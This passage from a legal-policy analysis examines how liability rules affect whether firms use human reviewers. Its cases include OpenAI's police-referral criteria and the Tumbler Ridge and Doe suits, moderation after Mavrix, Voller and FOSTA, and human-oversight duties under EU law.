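In June 2025, OpenAI required evidence of imminent and credible planning before it called the police. O'Leary's letter describes more flexible criteria, which cover users who may be close to violence even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing. Under these criteria, OpenAI would now tell the police about the account it closed in June 2025. Mental-health and behavioural experts now also help with difficult cases.

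OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

The federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because firms might otherwise avoid improving for fear of creating evidence against themselves. This rule may limit how plaintiffs can use OpenAI's damaging-looking admission that it would now make the call, but it may not cover all of the company's changes. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests some of the work came before the shooting. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer.

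If the new criteria were in place before February, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had recently closed. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, similarly asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A firm that keeps its reviewers' files may therefore have to reconsider thousands of old decisions whenever it improves its standards.

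### A reviewer who restored an account

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege that people did too little after software issued an alert. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in a California state court, a woman alleges that a person reversed the software's action. Her law firm, Edelson PC, was founded by the lawyer who leads the Tumbler Ridge cases.

According to the complaint, Doe's ex-boyfriend had been using ChatGPT to write pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent out to humiliate her. In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day. It contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion" and messages naming people he was stalking. The reviewer allegedly decided the deactivation had been a mistake, and OpenAI restored his access.

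In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action. She alleges that the company did nothing. The police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

Doe has not seen his conversations. Her account of the review rests partly on his emails with OpenAI that he copied to her, so it is unclear how much the reviewer saw. In April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

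Doe may have a better undertaking claim than the Tumbler Ridge families. The reviewer's decision to reopen the account increased the danger, although OpenAI could reply that the decision only restored the situation that existed before the software intervened. Doe can also argue that she relied on OpenAI's promise, if she would otherwise have done more to protect herself.

The Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over such a promise in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A woman's ex-boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them taken down, but Yahoo left them up for about two months. The court held that Section 230 barred her claim under section 323 of the Restatement, because removing posts is a publisher's work, but it let her sue over the broken promise. OpenAI might have less protection than Yahoo because ChatGPT wrote the reports about Doe.

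Doe's case shows a risk in letting people reverse software's decisions. Software closes some accounts that belong to novelists or worried parents, and a reviewer who restores one creates a record that the company considered the user safe. The company could avoid that risk by letting every automated closure stand. Users whose accounts were wrongly closed would then stay locked out, and few of them would have a claim worth bringing.

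### A shooting that OpenAI argues it could not foresee

OpenAI also faces a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, from a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. The company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. It argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

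A firm can more easily argue that a shooter was unknown to it if no employee read the shooter's conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cannot make that argument, though it can still argue that violent messages did not reveal a plan to attack a particular school. This is the clearest sign in these cases that human review can deprive a firm of a defence.

But the defence has limits, because the Florida plaintiff also blames what the chatbot wrote, and that claim does not depend on whether an OpenAI employee saw it. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into the company over the shooting.

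### Whether the suits punish looking

One interpretation of these cases is that having people review what users do increases a company's legal risk. The Tumbler Ridge suits centre on two reviewers who allegedly recognised the threat, and a company with no reviewers would have given the plaintiffs no such evidence. The other interpretation is that the suits punish only inaction. On this view, a company can protect itself by acting on what it finds, because the families would have had little reason to sue over OpenAI's reviewers if it had called the police in June 2025.

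The second interpretation works well when managers overruled the reviewers without a good reason. Holding a firm liable for that encourages it to listen to its specialists. But this interpretation works less well for routine doubtful cases, because a firm cannot report everyone its reviewers look at.

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. The reviewers refer four of those five to the police, along with 2% of the others. The police receive about 204 reports, about 200 of them on people who would never have attacked anyone. The firm also has files on 9,796 people it decided not to report, including one future attacker. If reporting that person too meant referring 10% of the others, the firm would send the police about 800 more reports on harmless people.

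The police may visit those people because of a story they wrote or something they confided in a bad week. Others may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to get help. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues for openness about companies' policies instead of more reporting to the police. Experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged similar caution. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

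Lawsuits are badly suited to finding the right balance, because the families of people who were killed have strong reasons to sue, while someone who had an unnecessary visit from the police usually does not. Companies that fear liability will therefore tend to report too much or review fewer conversations. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, Canadian officials have discussed a third option with OpenAI, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police need to know. That would move the decision away from a company worried about liability, but outsiders would see more private conversations.

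A firm's liability depends largely on what courts require of its reviewers. If it is liable only when they were careless, it can examine 10,000 accounts and miss one attacker without owing damages. It would still have to defend its reviewers' decision to a jury that knows about the later shooting, and that knowledge can make messages that were ambiguous at the time look like obvious warnings.

A firm that never monitored conversations would probably be safer against a claim that it failed to warn the police. It would have no reviewer's opinion to explain and no screening for anyone to rely on, and American courts have not imposed a general duty to monitor. If review raised the firm's chance of having to pay for each remaining attack above the website model's break-even point, the firm would face less liability without reviewers, even though more people would be attacked.

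That advantage covers only part of the firm's legal risk. A firm without reviewers would still face claims that its chatbot encouraged the violence, and probably more of them, since it would stop fewer dangerous users. Victims could point to rivals that monitor and argue that any careful chatbot company would do the same. It would also still receive letters from people like Doe, who already know who is threatening them.

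## What platforms did when review carried legal risk

A firm that would face less liability without reviewers may still keep them, because users and advertisers want moderation or because nobody at the firm has worked out that dropping them would reduce its liability. The best evidence that liability reduces review would be a firm that cut review soon after a ruling and gave the ruling as its reason. A cut that follows a ruling without that explanation is weaker evidence, since falling revenue or better software could also have caused it. The claim that firms must have cut review because they had a financial incentive to do so is only an inference.

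### Legal advice after *Mavrix*

In April 2017, the Ninth Circuit held in the LiveJournal case that a website might lose its copyright safe harbour if its moderators approved posts. The ruling made manual review riskier without changing what moderators cost, so it should have been a good test of how platforms respond to legal risk.

Law firms reacted quickly to the ruling. Fenwick's *Oh No They Didn’t!*, an alert to clients, described two "distasteful options" for a website that wanted to keep the safe harbour. It could stop using moderators or have them check every post for watermarks and other signs of infringement. Fenwick concluded that the ruling encouraged websites to exercise less oversight.

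Rosenfeld, Kumar and Herd (2017), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Website Can Lose DMCA Safe Harbor by Using Moderators*, predicted that websites might stop screening for infringement or at least "scale back any manual review". Their firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, published another version in September, after the court had clarified that blocking software did not count against a website. That version, *9th Circuit Holds Website Can Lose DMCA Safe Harbor by Using Moderators* (2017), used "stop" instead of "scale back".

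Other lawyers suggested smaller changes. CDAS's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Raises New Legal Risks for Websites That Use Moderators* told websites to be careful with their guidelines for accepting posts and to avoid giving the impression that moderators acted for them. Delaney and Chen (2017), in *Could the Use of Online Volunteers and Moderators Increase Your Company's Copyright Liability Exposure?*, advised companies to consider changing their practices and warned that employees were even more likely than volunteers to count as a company's agents. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought LiveJournal might have won if it had not overseen its volunteers. A website that followed all this advice could keep the same number of moderators but would train and supervise them less, which would probably make their decisions worse.

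An alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, told platforms to reconsider whether to use moderators. It also warned advertisers about contests in which someone picks the best entries submitted by the public.

None of these alerts shows what clients did. According to CDAS, Etsy, Pinterest, Tumblr and Kickstarter had supported LiveJournal in court, arguing that a ruling for Mavrix would endanger their businesses. Neither they nor LiveJournal seem to have announced that they were cutting human review because of the decision. They may have cut it quietly, or they may have changed little. The Ninth Circuit issued its more lenient *Motherless* decision a year later, and the law already differed elsewhere. In *BWP Media v. Clarity Digital* (2016), the Tenth Circuit had held that even a website's paid contractors could count as "users" whose posts the safe harbour covered.

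Small forums had more reason to stop reviewing. Plagiarism Today's *How LiveJournal Could Change DMCA Safe Harbor* pointed out that many communities could not survive a copyright lawsuit even if they won, so it might be safest for them to answer takedown notices and do nothing else. If volunteers on a hobby forum switched off their approval queue, there would probably be no public record of why. The claim that *Mavrix* reduced human review therefore rests on inference and lawyers' predictions.

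### *Fairfax Media v. Voller*

Australian courts created a different risk, which did not depend on whether anyone had reviewed the material. Dylan Voller's mistreatment in a youth detention centre in the Northern Territory became national news in 2016. Newspapers and broadcasters posted stories about him on their Facebook pages, and readers left comments that he considered defamatory. In 2017 he sued Fairfax Media, Nationwide News and the owner of Sky News Australia.

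To sue the companies instead of the commenters, Voller had to show that the companies had published the comments. The trial court considered that question first and ruled for him in 2019. On 8 September 2021 the High Court of Australia agreed by five votes to two, according to the law firm Allens (2021).

The majority held that a person who facilitates and encourages a communication participates in it enough to be its publisher, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of the judgment, *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Dylan Voller* (2021). The companies had done this by creating public pages and posting stories on them. The majority rejected their argument that a publisher must know about a statement and intend to convey it.

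This made a newspaper the publisher of a comment even if nobody there had seen it, but it did not make the newspaper automatically liable. Allens notes that the court left open the defence of innocent dissemination, which depends on the publisher's knowledge. Voller later settled with the companies, so his case did not establish how that defence would apply to an unmoderated page. *Voller* is therefore a clear test of what happens when publisher status does not depend on review, but only an approximate test of what happens when liability does not.

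Under strict liability in the website model, each comment would cost the publisher an average of $10 without review and $2 with it. The publisher would allow comments only if each was worth more than $2 plus the moderator's wages for reviewing it. Few comments under a newspaper's Facebook post are worth that much to the newspaper. Under the model, some publishers would therefore review more and others would close their comments.

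### Comments closed and comments moderated

At first publishers had few options, because Facebook did not let them switch comments off completely. After the 2019 ruling, *Landmark defamation decision* (Bartlett, Levitan and McGuire, 2019) advised page owners to use a word filter to hide nearly every comment, then release the acceptable ones after a person had read them. American lawyers had warned websites about this kind of pre-approval two years earlier because, under *Mavrix*, approving a post could create legal risk. Australian page owners already faced legal risk before reviewing any comments, and could reduce it by checking them.

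In March 2021 Facebook began letting media companies restrict who could comment on their public posts, according to Holding Redlich's *Facebook introduces new tools to restrict comments on public posts* (2021). Closing comments was therefore much easier by the time the High Court ruled.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Australian defamation ruling threatens media companies* (2021) reports how two large publishers responded to the ruling. Dave Earley, audience editor of the Guardian's Australian edition, said it would switch off comments on controversial stories and stop posting on Facebook about subjects likely to provoke readers, including politicians, Indigenous issues and court decisions. CNN asked Facebook to disable comments on all its posts in Australia. Facebook offered only to help it do so one post at a time, so CNN blocked Australians from its Facebook pages.

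Craig Thomson, who edits The Examiner, a smaller newspaper in Launceston, Tasmania, wrote that it had turned off Facebook comments because of the High Court's ruling. He had considered moderating them, but his journalists did not have time to watch Facebook for risky comments to delete. The newspaper kept a fully moderated comments section on its own website and encouraged readers to use that.

This is good evidence that liability changed behaviour, because the publishers acted after the ruling and named it as their reason. Thomson's account also shows the combined effect of liability and wages, since the ruling made unread comments too risky and the newspaper could not spare the staff to read them on Facebook. There was less discussion as a result, but a person checked more of what remained.

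Some organisations kept their comments open and watched them more closely. Catholic Education South Australia (2021) told schools to monitor all comments on their Facebook pages but not to switch them off. It knew that several councils and members of parliament had switched theirs off, but thought schools were much less likely to attract hostile comments.

These examples do not show how common each response was, and publishers who wanted the law changed had a reason to publicise how it had hurt them. But none of those publishers gave the legal risk of review as a reason for closing comments.

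### Australia's later reforms

The Australian states and territories then agreed on model legislation. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory were the first to bring it into force, on 1 July 2024. NSW Government's *Landmark laws to protect people caught up in digital defamation* presents the legislation as a response to *Voller*. The legislation creates a new defence for "digital intermediaries", a term that includes anyone who runs a Facebook page with comments. To use this defence, an intermediary must give people an easy way to complain, according to the law firm Thomson Geer. Hearsay, a legal journal, adds that the intermediary must act quickly to block or remove the material after a complaint.

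Other states followed at different speeds. Queensland passed its version in December 2025, promising new protection for media organisations and people who run online forums (Queensland Government, *Crisafulli Government delivers defamation reform to protect victims, community groups, and media*, 2025). South Australia's changes took effect on 15 December 2025, but the law firm HWL Ebsworth reports that the state adopted only some of the provisions on intermediaries.

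The new defence seems more likely to encourage publishers to monitor an inbox than to moderate proactively, contrary to what the article in Hearsay argues. A newspaper with a complaints address can leave comments unread until somebody objects, and it gains little protection by finding a libel first. In the website model, the defence greatly reduces the chance of paying for an unreviewed comment. Newspapers may reopen their comments as a result, but they have less reason to pay people to read them than they had under *Voller*.

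Queensland's *Defamation and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2025* also exempts services that only cache, carry or store material. Hearsay describes these functions as passive, so a service that takes a more active part in what users post may lose the exemption, as it might in Europe.

The staggered start dates could provide a better test than *Voller* did. Researchers could compare local newspapers in New South Wales with similar ones in states that had not yet changed their law, counting how many in each group reopened comments and how many had staff reading them. National newspapers would be less useful because they have readers in every state.

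### Craigslist's lawyers

In 2009 the classified advertising website Craigslist had about 30 employees and carried more than 40 million new advertisements a month. Some advertisements in its "erotic services" section offered prostitution. In November 2008 the company had agreed with 40 state attorneys general to discourage these, partly by charging advertisers a small fee by credit card, and the number of postings had dropped sharply.

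That did not satisfy Henry McMaster, the attorney general of South Carolina. On 5 May 2009 he gave Craigslist ten days to remove every feature that let people post such material on its South Carolina pages, and threatened to prosecute its managers if it did not. A week later the company closed the section and opened a new one called "adult services", in which a person checked every advertisement before it appeared. No other section had such checks.

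craigslist's *Complaint for Immediate Injunctive and Other Relief* (2009), which asked a federal court to stop McMaster, described the screening as voluntary. The company argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected it from prosecution under state law whether it screened or not. Minutes after his deadline passed, McMaster had announced that he would go ahead with a criminal investigation.

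Craigslist's chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, wrote that lawyers licensed to practise in the United States screened each advertisement, according to eWeek's *Craigslist 'Censorship' Sparks Free Speech Debate*. He said they rejected more than 700,000 in the first year, or about 1,900 a day. Craigslist had added human review because of legal pressure, and Section 230 allowed it to do so without losing its immunity.

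The arrangement lasted 16 months. *Craigslist Adult Services Section Shuts Down Permanently* (Eddy, 2010) reports that Craigslist removed the section on 3 September 2010, after attorneys general from 17 states demanded it. The attorneys general seem to have judged Craigslist by the advertisements its lawyers had let through, so rejecting 700,000 others did little to protect it. This resembles the problem in the website example, except that Craigslist faced political pressure and the threat of prosecution instead of damages.

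After Craigslist closed the section where lawyers screened advertisements, one of its managers told Congress that the advertisers would go to "countless other venues". Some of the trade moved to the site's own personals section, which did not have that screening. Zeng, Smith and Danaher, in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, cite earlier research that found advertisements for paid sex vastly outnumbering genuine personal ads there.

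### The closures of 2018

Congress removed part of Craigslist's protection in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that its conduct contributes to sex trafficking. FOSTA also limited Section 230's protection against claims by trafficking victims.

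Congress passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Two days later, Craigslist closed its personals section. Fortune (2018) quotes the company as saying that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not take the risk. The timing and the company's stated reason leave little doubt that it closed the section because of liability.

The closure's implications for human review are less clear. Craigslist could have had lawyers read the personals, as it had done with adult services. But FOSTA's penalties depend partly on intent and recklessness, and a prosecutor could have used a reviewer's approval of a suspicious advertisement as evidence of either. Reviewers would also have struggled to identify trafficking. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that advertisements rarely indicate that someone is being forced. Craigslist did not say whether it had considered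 screening. It may have rejected screening because of cost, because of the evidence it would create, or because a free service was not worth defending.

Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that many other companies closed or restricted services in response to FOSTA, including some that had little to do with sex trafficking. Like the Australian publishers, they cut back the activity that created the liability, which is often cheaper than supervising it.

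Zeng and colleagues measured what happened after Craigslist closed its personals and the government seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, on 6 April. They compared cities where people had used the two sites heavily with cities where people had used them less. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, rapes, murders of women or reports of sex trafficking. Within a month, other sites had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as the two had lost. The study cannot isolate the effect of FOSTA, because the Backpage seizure was a separate criminal case.

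Some of the trade moved from Craigslist, which by its own account had been unusually responsive to police requests, to websites that did not cooperate. GAO found that many operators had relocated overseas, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. By March 2021 prosecutors had used FOSTA's new offence only once, and no victim had won damages under that part of the law.

Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, studied the opposite change, the opening of the erotic services section in different cities at different times. They estimate that it probably reduced murders of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest this was because sex workers could screen clients better and work indoors more often. These results may be consistent with the later study, because the section gave sex workers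 a new way to find clients when it opened, but by 2018 those who lost Craigslist could switch to a similar site.

### What automation figures can show

No comparable ruling explains the growth of automated moderation on the largest platforms. YouTube shifted some work to software and then back to people without any change in its liability for users' videos. It relied on software even more in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, and removals nearly doubled to more than 11 million videos in the second quarter. It later gave more of the work back to people because the software was removing too many acceptable videos.

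In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred British moderation and safety jobs at risk, saying that automation already removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. New duties under Britain's Online Safety Act had taken effect only weeks earlier. TikTok was therefore planning to cut staff just as the law began to demand more moderation, which suggests that a penalty on review did not drive the cuts.

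The Digital Services Act requires large and medium-sized platforms to report their restrictions on users' content to a public database and to state whether software made the decision. These records are useful for studying removals, but they don't include posts that a moderator read and approved. A platform could therefore stop checking posts before publication without any obvious change in the data it reports.

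The automated share of removals can also rise without any moderator losing a job. If software deletes a million spam comments while a team of people removes 10,000 difficult posts, 99% of removals are automated. If the spam doubles, the share rises to 99.5%, although the team is doing the same work.

### Other reasons to automate

The volume of uploads alone explains much of the automation. At its 2020 upload rate, YouTube would need about 90,000 people watching for eight hours every day to see each video once at normal speed. Wages are another reason, particularly in the United States, where Section 230 means that a platform that dismisses its reviewers saves a lot in wages but hardly reduces the damages it pays.

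Reviewing disturbing material also harms the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Human review therefore creates a liability to reviewers that is separate from any liability to people whom users defame. A company could truthfully say that it was automating to reduce legal risk even if rules about publisher status or knowledge of content had not influenced it.

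Software has also become better at moderation. Older filters mostly matched words or known images, but a language model can apply a written policy to a post it has never seen. A firm might therefore replace moderators with such a model even if the law treated both the same.

The experience of YouTube and TikTok fits cost better than liability as the main reason firms cut human review. If liability were the main reason, firms should cut review most where it creates the most legal risk, such as the approval of posts that may infringe copyright, and keep it where Section 230 makes it legally safe. If cost were the main reason, they should automate wherever software is good enough. Liability may still matter at the margin, especially for small websites, but in the closures in Australia and at Craigslist, firms avoided liability by withdrawing services rather than by dismissing reviewers so as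 not to know what users had posted.

### AI companies

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it avoids human review because of liability. OpenAI came closest in the Walters case, when it used the lack of review in its defence, but it said it did not check every answer because doing so was not feasible, not because of liability. OpenAI's referral policy after the Tumbler Ridge shooting relies more on human judgment.

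The lack of public statements is weak evidence either way. A company that had stopped reviewing its chatbot's answers to avoid learning about false ones would have good reason not to admit it, because a plaintiff could present the admission as proof of willful blindness. Internal documents that emerge in lawsuits such as Starbuck's may be more informative than anything the companies have published.

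## Laws that push firms towards human review

A firm that gives up human review to avoid the risks described so far may face new ones. Some laws make the firm pay for harm that a reviewer would have prevented, while others require a reviewer or offer the firm an advantage for having one.

### Negligence

Human feedback helped OpenAI show that it had taken reasonable care in the Walters case. A victim can also use a lack of review as evidence of carelessness.

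A firm that does not use human review cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors don't either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided had they heard the radio weather forecasts. Many tugs had no reliable radio, but a US appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about AI companies that give medical advice no doctor has checked.

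The review also has to be good enough to count as care. Suppose a nurse approves every answer from an AI health service, and the service's log shows 900 approvals in an hour. That is four seconds per answer, and an injured patient's lawyer could use the log to show that the check was a formality. Two minutes per answer would be much better evidence of care, but would cost 30 times as much.

Negligence law may stop favouring human judgment if software becomes more reliable than the people checking it. Crootof and colleagues describe an argument that following diagnostic software will become the standard of care once the software performs well enough. A doctor who wrongly overruled the software would then be liable, so doctors would still be involved but have a strong reason to agree with it. Crootof and colleagues thought in 2023 that this was some way off, but medical AI has improved a great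 deal since.

Negligence law also gives firms no incentive to add human review where victims cannot sue. In the United States, Section 230 blocks most negligence claims over users' posts, so the incentive mainly affects firms whose own AI writes the text or whose products injure people.

### Product liability

Under product liability, a victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software as well as physical goods, and manufacturers are liable "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

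EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June 2026 that many countries were not making progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

Suppose an AI health app tells a user who is having a heart attack that the symptoms are indigestion, and the user goes to hospital too late. The court has to decide whether the app was as safe as people are entitled to expect. That decision does not depend on whether an employee read the app's answer or knew that the app made such mistakes.

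The developer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", so it does not protect a developer that never tested the app. In the website model's terms, q0 and q1 are about equal, and review reduces liability by reducing the number of injuries.

Review records can still matter as evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, and a tester's note that the app confuses heart attacks with indigestion would help to prove the defect. But withholding records, or never making any, has limited benefit for the developer. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the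 victim shows that a defect is likely. The developer may rebut either presumption, and careful test records could help it do so.

The directive will not help most people defamed by a post or a chatbot. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The magazine publisher that lost customers over a false post could not claim under it, because the publisher is a company and the directive does not cover lost business.

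### Compulsory oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. General chatbots and filters for users' posts are usually not high-risk.

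The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

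The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

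An employer that uses a high-risk hiring system will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. An alert overseer could therefore cause the employer a lot of trouble, but the employer could not avoid this trouble by having no overseer, because that would break the law.

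A deployer could still appoint an overseer who notices very little, and Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can easily prevent this. Automation bias has many causes, and the deployer controls some of them, such as tiredness and heavy workloads. However, the EU AI Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, and providers may decide that a warning in the instructions is enough.

It is also hard to prove that an overseer deferred to the machine. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The provider has defined a result as fair if the women's selection rate is at least 80% of the men's, and here it is 75%. If the overseer accepts the list, that one decision does not show whether they trusted the software too much or looked at the applications and found the choices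 fair. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for patterns, for example by using time stamps to check how long the overseer spent on each decision.

Product liability may partly offset this weakness. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might be able to use this presumption against the developer of a diagnostic system that doctors could not override.

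### Decisions made only by software

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives firms a reason to involve people in decisions. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm can avoid the restrictions by having a person make the decision.

A token reviewer is probably not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Crootof and colleagues cite guidance from European data protection authorities, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever the software recommends, the decision still counts as solely automated. Some scholars read "solely" more literally and argue that even nominal human involvement is enough.

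Crootof and colleagues also describe a gap in Article 22 that Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified. The article applies to the final decision, so it may miss software that largely determines the result at an earlier stage. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so having an employee at the end of the process does not necessarily exempt the score from the rule.

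The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for content moderation. Users can appeal if a platform removes their post or refuses to remove one they reported. The platform cannot decide these appeals by software alone and must have qualified staff supervise the decisions. Small platforms are generally exempt. If a person handling an appeal discovers that a post is illegal, the platform must remove it, but the rule prevents larger platforms from dismissing these staff to avoid such discoveries.

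### A label or an editor

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a firm that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

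The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the rule require someone who knows the subject to examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Correcting the grammar does not count as review, and neither does having a second AI system check the first. If AI software makes a substantive change to an article after an editor has approved it, the firm must label the article after all.

Article 50(4) gives firms no benefit for a quick glance, so its incentive is the opposite of the one in American copyright law, where Motherless's quick glances were legally safer than LiveJournal's careful selection.

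A person or company must also take editorial responsibility for the text. The Commission interprets this as "ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication, and says that their identity and contact details should be easy to find. Readers therefore lose a warning about how the firm produced the text, but gain a human check and somebody to hold to account.

The responsible person is not automatically liable for every error, because national law still determines when a false statement leads to damages. But publicly accepting responsibility makes it hard for a firm to argue later that the text was not its own. A firm whose own AI wrote the text may lose little by this, since a court may hold it directly liable anyway, as the Munich court did with Google. Giving up the label may be a greater disadvantage, since OpenAI's warnings about errors helped it in the Walters case, and a court might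 treat an AI label as a similar warning.

Most of the cost of the exemption is likely to be wages. Suppose a news website publishes 10,000 AI summaries a year, and an editor paid €40 an hour takes 15 minutes to check the facts in each. Review costs €10 per summary, or €100,000 a year. The website will pay this only if it expects to lose more money by labelling the summaries, perhaps because readers avoid labelled ones, or if it has other reasons to check them. Otherwise it will label the summaries and publish them without review, which Article 50(4) allows.

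A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not count as published text, so under this rule most chatbot answers need neither a label nor an editor.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

A law can encourage a firm to have a reviewer without encouraging it to have a good one. Crootof and colleagues describe several American examples. In one, software that helps health professionals make decisions can avoid needing approval as a medical device if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's developers worked with regulators to make sure their Sepsis Watch alert system qualified for this exemption.

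In another example, Texas teachers successfully challenged a scoring system used to evaluate them because they could not find out how it calculated their scores. Such a challenge is harder to win if an official considers the software's score before making the decision, which gives public bodies a reason to involve an official.

Liability can also push firms towards human review, because a human reviewer can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the system's developer. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the Act may create jobs that put people in this position.

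A law that makes individual reviewers, rather than the firm, liable for what they miss gives the firm a reason to employ them. In the website example, review raised the firm's expected liability from $200,000 to $400,000 a year, which gave it a reason to have no moderators. Suppose the law instead made the moderators pay that $400,000. The website would then save $200,000 a year, before wages, by employing them, even if they caught nothing. With ten moderators, each would owe an average of $40,000 a year. They would probably reject every doubtful post or refuse the job.

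Platforms usually cannot pass on damages in this way to moderators they employ, but a moderator may still lose their job over an error that the platform made likely by allowing four seconds per post. Legal risk shifts more easily to a reviewer who works for somebody else, such as a doctor who uses an outside company's diagnostic software. Crootof and colleagues note that the medical system IDx-DR is covered by malpractice insurance because it makes diagnoses without a doctor.

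The new product liability directive limits this kind of blame-shifting. If defective software and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of it from the doctor or hospital afterwards. But a court can reduce the compensation if the patient was also at fault. An app that tells patients to confirm every answer with a doctor makes the patient its last reviewer, and the developer can then argue that a patient who didn't check with a doctor was at fault.

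### Whether reviewers catch errors

Laws that require oversight rest on the assumption that people will notice a machine's mistakes. The researcher Ben Green examined more than 40 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that this assumption lacks empirical support, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. He also considers restrictions on "solely" automated decisions a superficial protection, and has proposed relying more on institutions than on individual overseers.

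Evidence on automation bias can be hard to interpret. The study of clinicians diagnosing ligament ruptures used a crossover design, in which the same participants work under each condition being compared. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance, but that figure alone does not show that the AI made the clinicians worse. Suppose a clinician made 20 errors without AI and 11 with it, including five from deferring to the software. Automation bias would still account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, even though the clinician made far fewer errors overall.

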